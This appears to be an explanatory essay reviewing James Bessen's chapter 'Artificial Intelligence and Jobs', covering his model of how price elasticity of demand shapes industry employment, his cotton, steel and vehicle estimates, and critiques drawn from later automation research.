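# James Bessen's "Artificial Intelligence and Jobs: The Role of Demand"

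## The question the chapter asks and the explanations it rejects

James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) is a chapter about what happens to employment in an industry when machines take over part of its work. It appears in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, which Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb edited for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization. The volume grew out of a September 2017 conference, and the University of Chicago Press published it in May 2019. The NBER had already circulated the chapter as a working paper, *AI and Jobs* (2018). Bessen, an economist, directs the Technology & Policy Research Initiative at Boston University and once ran a software company, according to the university's profile *James Bessen*.

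Most of the statistical work is in a companion paper, Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017), which Bessen (2019) later published in the journal *Economic Policy*. The chapter shares long passages with the companion paper almost word for word, but discusses AI at greater length. The companion paper also explains the data sources and how Bessen fitted his demand curves. In April 2026, Boston University noted in *Will AI bring a “jobpocalypse”?* (2026) that the *Financial Times* had discussed the companion paper.

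Bessen wrote when many people worried about mass unemployment. He opens with a much-cited paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who concluded that computers put a substantial share of jobs at risk. He replies that automation has raised employment in an industry at some times and lowered it at others, depending on how strongly buyers responded to lower prices.

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. If a bakery sells 400 loaves a day and its bakers make 20 loaves an hour, the day's bread takes 20 hours of work. With a better oven they make 22 loaves an hour, and the same bread takes about 18 hours. The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the bakery with the new oven cuts its price by 10 percent. If customers buy 20 percent more bread, ε is 2, and the bakery needs almost 22 hours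 of work to make 480 loaves. If they buy only 3 percent more, ε is 0.3, and it needs less than 19 hours. Economists call demand elastic when ε is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when income rises by one percent. If a family earns 10 percent more and buys 4 percent more bread, its income elasticity for bread is 0.4.

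### Jobs that rose before they fell

In 1958 the American broadwoven textile industry, which weaves cloth from cotton and manmade fibers, employed over 300,000 production workers. By 2011 it employed 16,000. Over the same period, the number of production workers in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign trade took some of these jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. He relies on a 1999 study by Robert Rowthorn and Ramana Ramaswamy, which does not cover the last dozen years of the period.

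The period before the job losses needs explaining. The textile, steel and motor vehicle industries added workers for decades while output per hour climbed fast, and all three have spent more decades gaining jobs than losing them. Employment in each industry follows an inverted U, a long rise and a later fall, with productivity growing throughout. Bessen cites Francisco Buera and Joseph Kaboski, and Dani Rodrik, for the view that this pattern is common across manufacturing. But employment in motor vehicles peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles. Bessen therefore studies industries individually, since a force acting on manufacturing as a whole would be unlikely to produce peaks so far apart.

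Over the nineteenth century, labor productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If output had grown only as much as consumption, producing it would have taken a little over three times as many hours of work. The true increase in American mill work was probably larger, because Americans bought most of their factory cloth from Britain at the start of the century, and American mills' output grew faster than consumption as they took over that market. Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, reports estimates that the cloth New England mills produced in 1807 was worth only about 8 percent as much as the cloth imported from Britain.

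The comparison is less direct evidence of how buyers respond to price than it looks. Rosenbloom notes that in the century after 1790, the American population grew more than fifteenfold and real output per head about threefold. The dates do not match Bessen's exactly, but they are close enough for a rough division. A hundredfold rise in total consumption, spread over fifteen times as many people, comes to about seven times as much cloth per person. If the population had not grown, a sevenfold rise in consumption and a thirtyfold rise in productivity would have cut the hours of work by about three quarters. Cotton mills kept hiring over the century as a whole because the number of customers grew so much, in addition to any effect of cheaper cloth on how much each customer bought. Higher incomes also explain part of the sevenfold rise per person.

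Bessen could still be right. Demand could have been very elastic in the early decades and inelastic well before 1900, and his own per-capita estimates start high and fall. But the thirtyfold and hundredfold figures do not prove the claim by themselves.

### Productivity growth as the explanation

In 1967, the economist William Baumol offered one of the standard explanations of industrial decline. If productivity grows quickly in manufacturing and slowly in services, and people keep consuming the two in roughly steady proportions, manufacturing needs a shrinking share of the workforce and workers move into services. This explanation fits the late twentieth century well.

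This explanation fits the nineteenth century less well. If faster productivity growth drains workers from a sector, workers should have moved from factories to farms. Bessen puts annual productivity growth between 1840–60 and 1900–10 at 2.4 percent in corn, 2.3 percent in oats and 2.6 percent in wheat. Productivity grew faster, at 3 percent a year, in cotton textiles from 1820 to 1900 and in steel from 1860 to 1900. Yet agriculture's share of employment fell while employment in cotton and steel rose sharply.

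The gap was wider than Bessen reports, which strengthens his argument. His farm figures come from Parker and Klein's *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10* (1966), which compares 1839 with the average of 1907–11. With 1839 set at 100, they put output per hour at the end of the period at 417 for wheat, 363 for oats and 365 for corn. Over seventy years, that is growth of about 2 percent a year for wheat and a little under 2 percent for the other two. Bessen's higher rates fit a span of about 55 years, roughly the distance between the midpoints of the two date ranges in the study's title.

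A defender of Baumol could answer that farming is a special case, since people can eat only so much, and that farms had more workers than they needed. Bessen allows for the second point, citing W. Arthur Lewis's work on surplus farm labor. But if limited appetite for food is part of the explanation, then which sector gains workers depends on demand as well as on differences in productivity growth.

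Bessen's column for general readers, *Automation and jobs*, also points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising in the nineteenth century and when it was falling in the late twentieth. He is responding to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had argued that rapid productivity growth raises the demand for labor and mediocre growth lowers it. In the companion paper, cotton productivity grows 3.0 percent a year from 1820 to 1900 and 2.9 percent a year from 1820 to 1995. A growth rate that barely changed cannot explain why employment first rose and then fell. I find this a stronger objection than the one based on farms, because it compares each industry with itself.

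### Income as the explanation

A second tradition starts from what people buy as they grow richer. In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel found that wealthier households spend a smaller share of their budgets on necessities, a pattern economists call Engel's law. Colin Clark built on it in 1940, arguing that food, clothing and housing all have income elasticities below one, which means that demand for them grows more slowly than income as a country gets richer. If productivity is also rising, employment in the industries that make these goods falls even faster.

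Bessen accepts that this might explain the decline of the late twentieth century, but again objects that it doesn't explain the rise. If cotton cloth is a necessity, its consumption should have lagged behind incomes in the nineteenth century too, but it grew dramatically. He argues that cloth must have been a luxury then, and that the theory doesn't explain why a supposedly innate taste would have changed. The rough figures above confirm that consumption outpaced income, with people using about seven times as much cloth on about three times the income. They don't establish that cloth was a luxury in the technical sense, because its price was also falling. Engel's law could have held for cloth all along, with lower prices accounting for the rest of the growth. That conclusion would support Bessen's theory better than the one he draws.

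Kiminori Matsuyama's 2002 model comes closest to what Bessen wants, because its income elasticity changes. Consumers rank their wants in a hierarchy. As their incomes grow, they satisfy the most pressing want, stop buying much more of that product and move on to the next. Since some households are richer than others, a product spreads gradually from the rich to everyone else, and then demand for it saturates. The model can produce an inverted U, and even industries that rise one after another, as textiles, steel and cars did. Bessen accepts all this but doubts that rising income started each industry's growth.

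### Why Bessen puts price first

Bessen bases part of his case on timing. Consumption of cotton cloth soared after the power loom reached American mills in 1814. Steel consumption grew after the adoption of the Bessemer steelmaking process, which he dates to 1856, and car sales took off after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. Each innovation made the product cheaper to produce, and there is no obvious sign that consumers had just satisfied some earlier want.

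Slow income growth strengthens the point for cotton. Output per head grew only about 0.6 percent a year between 1790 and 1830, according to Rosenbloom. Demand for cotton textiles grew at peak rates of 8 or 9 percent a year in the decades after 1815, according to the historian Robert Zevin, whose work Bessen discusses in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*. Population growth accounts for a little under 3 percentage points of that. Income alone could explain the rest only if the income elasticity of demand were around nine, which is hard to believe for cloth.

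There were also causes other than the loom. Zevin himself mainly credited the growing population of the West, but also rising incomes, urbanization, costly substitutes and cheaper transport. Politics mattered too. The Embargo Act of 1807 shut out British cloth, and Rosenbloom describes a rush of new mills in the following years, before any American power loom was running. When peace came in 1815, British fabric returned in large quantities and cloth prices fell sharply, so some of the cheap cloth Americans bought in those years was not a result of American productivity.

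Income growth also looks minor next to the changes in productivity and prices. Bessen reports that from 1810 to 2011, real output per head in the United States rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and inflation-adjusted prices "correspondingly fell by three orders of magnitude". From 1860 to 2011, output per head rose seventeenfold, while output per hour in steel rose over a hundredfold and steel prices fell "by a similar proportion".

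This comparison fails under the chapter's own model, in which the price of cloth equals the hourly wage divided by output per hour. In that model, an eight-hundredfold rise in productivity cuts the price eight hundredfold relative to wages. But wages rose a great deal over those two centuries. If they roughly kept pace with output per head, the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell about 27-fold, close to the thirtyfold rise in income. The same calculation for steel gives a fall of about sixfold, well short of the seventeenfold rise in income. The eight-hundredfold fall is in the hours of work needed to buy cloth, so it already includes the growth of wages. It is a good measure of how affordable cloth became, but it cannot show that price mattered more than income. The case that price did matter more therefore rests mainly on timing.

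*AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), cites Bessen for the income elasticity of demand. Richer households may not want more cars or fridges but will probably want more health care, so job growth shifts between sectors. The review also describes how lower prices raise employment if consumers buy much more, but it does not attribute this to Bessen. His model allows for both effects, but the chapter's central claim is about a price elasticity of demand that falls over time. A reader who knew the chapter only from that citation would mistake it for a version of Engel's law, which Bessen calls incomplete.

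The claim covers only employment in the affected industry. Workers who lose jobs in steel may find others in hospitals or warehouses, but Bessen leaves such economy-wide effects to other chapters of the volume. He also assumes that the industry is a small enough part of the economy that its productivity gains do not noticeably change national income or wages. This assumption is reasonable for cotton cloth, but less so for a technology that many industries adopt at once.

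## How demand turns productivity growth into job gains and then losses

With wages and national income fixed, Bessen can follow a productivity gain through a single industry in a few lines of algebra. His example is cloth. Output q equals output per hour, A, times hours of work, L:

q = A · L

A rise in A represents labor-augmenting technical change, meaning change that lets each worker produce more. An hour of work costs the wage w and yields A yards, so each yard costs w/A to make. A mill that charged more would lose its customers to rivals, and a mill that charged less would lose money. Competition therefore sets the price p:

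p = w / A

Mills make as much cloth as buyers want at that price, a quantity written D(p). Since D(p) must equal A · L, the hours of work are

L = D(p) / A

A better loom raises A, which reduces the hours that a given amount of cloth requires. It also lowers the price, and people buy more. If A rises by one percent, the price falls by one percent and sales rise by ε percent. Hours of work change by the difference:

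percentage change in L = (ε − 1) × percentage change in A

The formula is exact only for small changes, but for the bakery's 10 percent gain it comes within a percentage point of the true figure in both cases.

Productivity growth raises employment when ε is above 1 and lowers it when ε is below 1. Faster growth makes the effect larger but does not change its direction. If ε is 3, productivity growth of 2 percent a year adds 4 percent a year to employment, and growth of 4 percent adds 8 percent. If ε is 0.5, the same growth rates cut employment by 1 and 2 percent a year. Bessen uses this result to argue against Martin Ford, whose 2015 book *Rise of the Robots* warned of mass unemployment because computers improve so quickly. Bessen qualifies the result in the companion paper, noting that faster progress also means demand stops being elastic sooner.

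### Why the elasticity falls

To explain why ε would change, Bessen draws on Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the value of public works in 1844. Dupuit noticed that people value the same material differently for different purposes. Each time stone gets cheaper, people who already build with it save money. Others start using it for purposes that weren't worth the old price, such as replacing brick or wood, or paving roads.

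Cloth works the same way. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its owner, while draperies are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. Bessen describes these values with a preference distribution. The density f(v) gives the yards of cloth that would go to uses worth v per yard, and F(p) gives the share of all potential yards that are worth less than the price p. If 1 stands for the quantity people would take if cloth were free, then

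D(p) = 1 − F(p)

ε = p · f(p) / (1 − F(p))

The numerator measures the uses that a small price cut would add, and the denominator measures the uses that buyers can already afford. A modest cut can multiply sales when the price is high and few people buy, but it adds little when the price is low and buyers can already afford nearly every worthwhile use.

The arithmetic is easy if values follow an exponential distribution, with many low-value uses and progressively fewer high-value ones. Demand is then D(p) = e^(−λp), and its elasticity is λp. A larger λ means that values cluster closer to zero. The table uses λ = 4 and a wage of 1, so the price is 1/A.

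| Output per hour, A | Price, p | Quantity bought, D(p) | Elasticity, ε | Hours of work, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 2 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.607 | 0.5 | 0.076 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.779 | 0.25 | 0.049 |

Productivity doubles from each row to the next. The first doubling multiplies sales more than sevenfold, so hours of work nearly quadruple. The last raises sales by only 28 percent, so hours fall by more than a third. Employment peaks where ε equals 1. Buyers' tastes stay the same throughout, and so does the rate of technical progress if the doublings come at equal intervals. If productivity grows 3 percent a year, the industry takes about 47 years to reach peak employment. At 6 percent, it reaches the same peak in about 24 years.

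Total spending on cloth also shows why jobs rise and then fall. Since A equals w/p, hours of work equal p · D(p)/w, which is total spending on cloth divided by the wage. Spending is close to zero both when cloth is so expensive that hardly anyone buys it and when cloth is almost free, so it must rise and fall in between. This holds for any preference distribution with a finite average value, though employment could rise and fall more than once if the distribution is unusual enough.

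Bessen proves two narrower propositions. One applies to distributions with a single peak, at the most common value. Once the price is below that value, ε falls as the price falls further, because p gets smaller, f(p) gets no larger, and 1 − F(p) grows. This proposition does not guarantee that ε was ever above 1, and it does not cover the exponential case, whose peak is at zero.

The other proposition covers four common distributions: normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform. (In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, which leaves a long tail of high-value uses.) For each, demand is elastic above a threshold price and inelastic below it. If an industry's price starts above the threshold and ends below it, employment rises and then falls in an inverted U. An industry whose price starts below the threshold loses jobs from its first productivity gain.

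An industry can start losing jobs while most potential demand is still unmet, so "large unmet needs" are not enough to guarantee job growth. If the values of different uses are spread evenly between zero and some maximum (a uniform distribution), employment peaks when buyers have half of all the cloth they could want. With an exponential distribution, it peaks at 37 percent. If demand has a constant elasticity, which economists often assume for convenience, employment has no such peak. Bessen fits lognormal curves to his three industries, and whether the fit is convincing depends on the data.

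### What rising wages do

Buyers also grow richer over time. Bessen accounts for this with a consumer who divides her time between work and leisure. She buys cloth for a use if it is worth at least the time she must work to pay for it. The parameter α represents how much her reluctance to give up that time may change as her wage, w, rises. She buys cloth for every use worth more than p · w^(α−1), and her income elasticity of demand is (1 − α) · ε.

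If α is zero, her demand depends only on p/w, the hours she must work to buy a yard. A one percent raise has the same effect as a one percent price cut, so the price and income elasticities are equal. If α is 0.5, the raise has half the effect. In the companion paper, none of Bessen's estimates of α differs significantly from zero, and he draws his main demand curves with α set to zero.

Bessen's estimate of α, which isn't significantly different from zero, gives him a better argument for emphasizing productivity over income than his introduction's comparison of prices and incomes. When wages rise across the economy, cloth costs more to make and buyers have more to spend. If α is zero, these two effects cancel exactly, and demand depends only on output per hour in the cloth industry. But the true value of α could still be some way from zero, so the cancellation is an assumption consistent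 with the data rather than a finding.

The model also requires that cloth has no close substitutes, or that the prices of any substitutes stay fairly steady. If linen became cheap at the same time, buyers would compare the two, and a demand curve for cloth alone would be misleading.

### When savings do not reach the buyer

In Bessen's price equation, wages are the only cost and competition passes every saving on to the customer. Suppose instead that a one percent productivity gain lowers the price by only θ percent, where θ is the pass-through. Sales then rise by θ · ε percent, and employment grows only if

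θ · ε > 1

With θ at 0.5, hours rise only if the elasticity of demand is above 2. In an industry with ε at 1.5 and productivity growth of 2 percent, full pass-through raises sales by 3 percent and hours by 1 percent. With half pass-through and the same technology and demand, the price falls 1 percent, sales rise 1.5 percent and hours fall by half a percent. In the worked example, half pass-through cuts peak hours from 0.092 to 0.034, though the peak stays at A = 4 by coincidence.

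Firms with few rivals may keep part of the savings from higher productivity as profit. Even under fierce competition, prices can fall by less than productivity rises, because labor is only part of the cost of most products. If wages make up a third of costs and other costs don't change, a one percent gain in output per hour can lower the price by only about a third of a percent. The elasticity of demand would then have to be above 3 for employment to grow.

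Bessen checks his price equation in the companion paper. He compares output per hour with the wage divided by the price, and finds a correlation of 0.98 for textiles and 0.88 for steel. The steel correlation rises to 0.98 if the series stops in 1974, before energy and materials became a much larger part of costs. He has no suitable price series for motor vehicles. The check is weaker than it looks, because two series can be highly correlated even if one grows half as fast as the other.

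Incomplete pass-through would do only limited damage to Bessen's argument, because his preferred estimates relate demand to output per hour, not price. They would then measure θ · ε, which is what determines employment. His predictions about jobs would still hold, although "price elasticity" would be the wrong label for what he estimated. But the simple rule that any elasticity above 1 creates jobs can give the wrong answer when someone applies it to an elasticity measured from prices in another industry.

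### Machines that replace workers

A more basic objection is to Bessen's treatment of automation as an increase in A, the productivity of each worker. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Work*, a chapter of the same NBER volume, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) instead divide production into tasks and define automation as machines doing some of those tasks in place of people. In a later survey, Restrepo explains that automation lowers costs, which raises the demand for labor, but also displaces workers from the tasks that machines now do.

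A small example compares the two approaches. Suppose a yard of cloth takes ten tasks, each costing $1 in wages, and machines take over five of them at 50 cents each. Labor per yard halves, so output per hour doubles, as in Bessen's model. But the price falls only from $10 to $7.50, because the machines cost $2.50 per yard. Sales must double to keep everyone employed, and a 25 percent price cut achieves that only if ε is about 2.4. If the machines cost 90 cents per task, the price falls to $9.50 and the required elasticity is over 13. If they cost nothing, the price falls to $5 and an elasticity of 1 is enough.

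Within one industry, much of the disagreement is over pass-through, the share of cost savings that reaches buyers as lower prices. The technologies most dangerous to jobs are those barely cheaper than the workers they replace, since they remove just as much work but lower prices very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo have elsewhere called this "so-so" automation.

Bessen replies that machines rarely take over a whole occupation. Bessen (2016), *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, defines automation as machines taking over one or more tasks of an occupation, and argues that this augments the labor of the people who do the rest. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew. The remaining 2 percent mattered because higher sales can keep weavers employed only if each yard still needs some human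 work.

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Automation*, illustrate the point with loan officers. Software can approve a credit card from a standard set of data. Lending to a business may still require a loan officer to look over its premises, talk to its customers and decide whether its managers are trustworthy.

This answers Frey and Osborne, who had a panel judge which occupations machines could fully automate. It is a weaker answer to Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose argument doesn't depend on any occupation disappearing. In the cloth example, people still do half of the tasks, yet employment falls unless demand is quite elastic. Bessen himself wrote in his 2016 paper that partial automation can eliminate jobs if demand is inelastic or if the work moves to another occupation. For example, typesetters lost work to graphic designers when desktop publishing software let designers compose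 pages themselves.

There is also direct evidence of displacement. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to measure labor-saving and labor-augmenting technology separately, and found that exposure to the labor-saving kind reduced workers' earnings. Restrepo surveyed the empirical literature and found wide qualitative support for displacement effects. These findings are consistent with the inverted U, because an industry can add jobs while the workers whose tasks it automates earn less. But they make it hard to treat all automation as a rise in A.

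### AI that fills whole positions

Under complete automation, a high elasticity might still help people if cheaper production creates new positions and humans get some of them. Fofanah (2026) explored this in *Displacement Is Endogenous* with a simulation of 300 human job seekers and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. Humans find openings slowly, while AI workers apply to five firms every period. AI workers cost 70 percent of the human wage and fill whole positions. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and replace an employee with an AI worker if the saving over twelve periods exceeds the cost of dismissal. Wages stay fixed. Fofanah ran each setting 30 times with AI and 30 times without, using the same random seeds.

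AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, 4.1 points at 2, and 0.7 points at 4. At 8, the increase was 0.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI workers ended up with about a third of all jobs at every elasticity, but AI led firms to expand more when elasticity was higher. At 1.5, firms had 291 positions with AI and 245 without it, and at 8 they had 367 with AI and 277 without it.

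Bessen's formula would predict job growth in all four settings, since every elasticity is above 1. It correctly predicts growth in positions, but humans don't win enough of them. The price of AI matters in the way the cloth example suggests. With an elasticity of 2 and AI workers as expensive as humans, firms dismissed nobody, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points, more than twice the increase with cheap AI. Expensive AI workers still won openings because they applied more widely and persistently than humans, while firms had less reason to grow.

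The simulation uses invented parameters to study a mechanism, and Fofanah says its results are not estimates for real markets. Its elasticity also differs from Bessen's because it describes the demand facing a single firm and stays constant as the price falls. Since the simulation covers only elasticities above 1, it cannot reproduce the falling half of the inverted U. It is best read as measuring how much extra demand people need when their competitors can do the entire job.

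### When many firms automate at once

Finally, Bessen assumes that the industry is too small to affect anyone's income except its own workers'. For a single industry, the effects this leaves out may well be favorable. Bessen, Goos and colleagues point out that cheaper cloth also changes employment in cotton growing and clothing, and that the extra national income raises demand for other goods. They cite David Autor and Anna Salomons, who found that productivity growth often reduced employment in the industry where it happened but raised it overall.

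Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study the unfavorable case, in which the laid-off workers are important customers of the firms. Suppose ten firms each pay workers $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. Workers spend half of their income on what these firms sell, and laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their wages from new work or benefits. Each automated task saves its firm $70 but reduces the ten firms' total sales by $35. The firm that automates loses only $3.50 of this, and its nine rivals lose the other $31.50.

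Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would choose as a group. If AI cost $80, a firm that automated a task would save $20 and lose only $3.50. If all ten firms did so, each would be $15 worse off per task. Firms that foresee this still automate, because a firm that holds back alone gives up the saving and still loses sales when the others lay off workers. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales it causes. Of the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider, only a tax on each automated task fully removes the excess automation. Retraining reduces it, and if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

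Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model leaves out almost everything that Bessen emphasizes. In the basic version, output is fixed, so lower costs do not increase sales. An extension lets AI raise output, but total spending still depends only on incomes, which is equivalent to assuming a demand elasticity of 1. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector, and the effect is smaller if they spend some. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way, because it requires layoffs to outpace the creation of new jobs.

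Still, the two models together complicate Bessen's optimism about elastic markets. When α is near zero, his income elasticity equals ε, so a one percent fall in buyers' incomes cuts sales by ε percent. The industries where cheaper output would create the most jobs would therefore also lose the largest share of sales if their customers' incomes fell.

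## The evidence from cotton, steel and motor vehicles

To trace a demand curve over a century or more, Bessen needs to know how much Americans bought per person and how much a worker produced in an hour. In the November 2017 draft of the companion paper, he measures quantities in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. He calculates consumption per person by adding net imports to production and dividing by population. For labor productivity, he counts only production workers' hours, so an industry that replaced machine operators with engineers would appear to need less labor.

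Bessen had to estimate parts of these long series. For cloth between 1840 and 1950, he assumes that mills made three yards from each pound of cotton, an old rule of thumb that he checked against twentieth-century figures. He adds synthetic fibers from 1930 and, for 1820, 9.6 million yards of cotton cloth made by households. He ignores steel imports from 1890 to 1957 and estimates the number of auto workers in 1910 and 1920 from census samples. These shortcuts probably matter little when the quantities change a hundredfold, but they matter more in the earliest years, when the quantities were tiny.

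Bessen doesn't adjust for quality, so a Model T and a modern pickup each count as one vehicle. He argues that this is harmless because he leaves quality out of both demand and productivity. He is right about the direction of the effect on jobs. If workers build 2 percent more vehicles per hour each year and sales per person grow 0.5 percent, the elasticity is 0.25. If vehicles also get 2 percent better each year, both growth rates rise by 2 points, and the elasticity becomes 2.5/4, or about 0.63. Counting quality improvements moves the elasticity toward 1 but never past it. However, it does change what "satiated" means, because people who no longer want more cars may still want better ones.

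### The fitted curves

Bessen assumes that the values of different uses follow a lognormal distribution, which gives the demand curve

D = γ × [1 − Φ((−ln A − μ) / σ)]

D is consumption per person, A is output per hour, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The saturated level, γ, is what each person would consume if the product were almost free. The parameter μ determines how productive the industry must be before people buy half of that amount, and σ measures how widely values are spread. Nonlinear least squares finds the γ, μ and σ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. In the main version, only labor productivity changes demand from year to year.

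| | Cotton cloth | Raw steel | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1820–1995 | 1860–1982 | 1910–2007 |
| Observations | 52 | 35 | 61 |
| Early elasticity | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Late elasticity | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
| Saturated yearly consumption, γ | 133 yards per person | 0.68 tons per person | 65 per 1,000 people |
| Spread of values, σ | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
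| R-squared | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.984 |

An R-squared of 0.982 means that the curve accounts for 98.2 percent of the variation in consumption. Bessen still calls the elasticities "very rough" in the chapter, which is a fair description of the early ones. The cotton figure is for 1810, ten years before the stated sample begins. His estimates for the same curve imply an elasticity of only about 1.5 for 1820.

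The fitting method also gives the early years very little weight, because it minimizes the gaps between the curve and the data in yards, tons and vehicles rather than in percentages. On the fitted curve, Americans used about 13 pounds of steel per person in 1860, against a saturated level of 1,360 pounds, so doubling or halving actual consumption in 1860 would barely affect the fit. The problem is worst for vehicles. The parameters and the elasticity of 6.77 together imply that Americans bought one vehicle for roughly every 13,000 people in 1910, or about 7,000 in all. American factories built well over 100,000 that year, so the highest elasticity in the table comes from a part of the curve that fits the data badly.

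A second set of regressions in the companion paper helps check these estimates. Bessen fits a quadratic curve to the logarithms of consumption and productivity, which gives a 10 percent error the same weight in any year. He uses it to test whether the elasticity was constant, and firmly rejects that for all three industries. The coefficients also imply early elasticities, which he does not report, of about 1.4 for cotton in 1810, 3.7 for steel in 1860 and 2.6 for vehicles in 1910, at the same productivity levels. So early demand for steel and vehicles still looks clearly elastic. The evidence for cotton is weaker, since its elasticity on this curve was only about 1.1 by 1820. The historian Robert Zevin guessed that cotton's elasticity started at around 2.5 and then declined, which is closer to Bessen's main estimate.

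The quadratic curve is also flawed, because by the end of the samples it implies that cheaper cloth and steel reduced consumption, which makes little sense. The lognormal curve levels off instead, which is a good reason to prefer it for the later decades.

### From consumption to jobs

To predict employment, Bessen multiplies predicted consumption per person by population, takes out the part that imports supply, and divides by a worker's annual output:

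production workers = (D × population) / ((1 + import penetration) × A × hours per year)

Import penetration here is net imports relative to domestic production. For 1820 and earlier, Bessen also subtracts the labor of people who wove at home. He finds that the predictions follow the long rise and fall of employment well. Actual employment fell below the predictions in the Great Depression, and vehicle plants employed more people than predicted during the Second World War. The predictions also fail for textiles after 1995 and for steel after 1982.

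The employment predictions usefully translate the demand curve into jobs, but their match with actual employment doesn't test the curve separately. The formula uses actual figures for population, imports, hours and productivity, and productivity is itself output divided by hours of work. If the curve reproduced consumption perfectly, the formula would therefore give the true number of workers by arithmetic, whatever had caused consumption to grow.

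The formula also brings in population growth, which the simple model leaves out. If hours per worker stay the same and imports keep their share, the number of workers grows by

(ε − 1) × productivity growth + population growth

If productivity grows 3 percent a year and population grows 2 percent, employment in an industry keeps rising until the price elasticity of demand, ε, falls below about one third. Employment can therefore peak long after ε falls below 1.

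### When demand stopped being elastic

On Bessen's main estimates, demand had reached about 24 percent of its saturated level in cotton, 52 percent in steel and 70 percent in vehicles when ε fell to 1. He doesn't give these figures, but they can be calculated from the spreads in the table. In cotton, productivity growth therefore began to reduce the number of jobs per customer while about three quarters of potential demand was still unmet.

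The differences come from σ, which measures how widely the values of different uses are spread. A small price cut makes more new uses affordable when those values lie close together than when they are far apart. Bessen uses this to explain why employment grew faster in motor vehicles than in cotton textiles, even though productivity grew faster in textiles. He also speculates that countries with more equal incomes gain industrial jobs faster because their buyers are more similar.

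In the chapter, Bessen expects elastic demand when a technology serves large unmet needs among people with "diverse preferences and uses". This seems to conflict with his own demand curve. If two industries have reached the same share of potential demand, the one with more diverse uses has the lower elasticity on that curve. But its elasticity also falls more slowly as prices drop, so an industry with diverse uses may have a longer but weaker boom.

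The exact percentages depend heavily on how the model is set up. If Bessen allows wages a separate effect, or replaces productivity with the ratio of price to wage, the turning point ranges from about 5 to 24 percent for cotton, 18 to 66 percent for steel and 13 to 70 percent for vehicles. The ranking of the three industries could easily be wrong, although cotton's turning point stays below a quarter of the market in every version.

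For cotton, ε reaches 1 on the main curve when a worker produces about 2.3 yards an hour. At the growth rates Bessen reports, American mills reached that level around 1860, or about two decades earlier on the quadratic curve. Yet mills went on adding workers for decades. If these estimates are right, automation created jobs in the early decades of the cotton boom, but in the second half the new jobs came from population growth, and better machines were already holding employment back.

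### Productivity or the passage of time

Consumption and productivity could move together for reasons other than the one in the model. A surge in demand might push up prices, or lead mills to bring in less productive workers and machines. Either would bias the estimates, a problem economists call endogeneity. Bessen addresses it by using the calendar year and its square as instruments. This keeps only the part of productivity growth that follows a smooth trend over time, which a temporary surge in demand shouldn't affect.

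The estimates for cotton and steel hardly change, while those for vehicles shift more. Formal tests do not reject, at the usual 5 percent level, the assumption that productivity is free of this bias, but the p-values for cotton (0.096) and vehicles (0.073) are low enough that Bessen acknowledges some concern. He says he wants accurate predictions more than unbiased coefficients. As a further check, he drops productivity and predicts demand from the calendar year alone. The two sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.971 for textiles, 0.987 for steel and 0.751 for vehicles.

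Bessen finds this reassuring, and it does answer worries about temporary surges in demand. But it exposes a bigger problem, because if the date predicts cotton and steel consumption almost as well as productivity does, then anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as incomes, cities or transport networks, would probably fit about as well. The calendar year is a doubtful instrument for the same reason, since it is valid only if time affected demand solely through productivity.

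Adding wages to the curve does not show clearly how they affected demand. In cotton, the estimate of α, the parameter that governs how wages affect demand, is −0.06 with a standard error of 0.58, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.2 to 1.1. At the upper end, higher wages would have had no effect on cloth sales, while at the lower end a raise would have increased sales more than twice as much as an equal percentage cut in price. Wages and productivity rose together for so long that Bessen cannot separate their effects precisely. In his later column for general readers, he reports that a fuller analysis, which accounts for changes in income, shows the same decline in the response of demand to productivity.

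Vehicles are the most informative case because their productivity did not follow a smooth trend. It was far higher in 1920, after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line, than in 1910. Predictions based on the date and predictions based on productivity differ most around this jump, though the data are also thinnest there. A sudden jump in productivity followed by a surge in sales is better evidence for Bessen's mechanism than a century of steady growth in both.

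### Substitutes and imported goods

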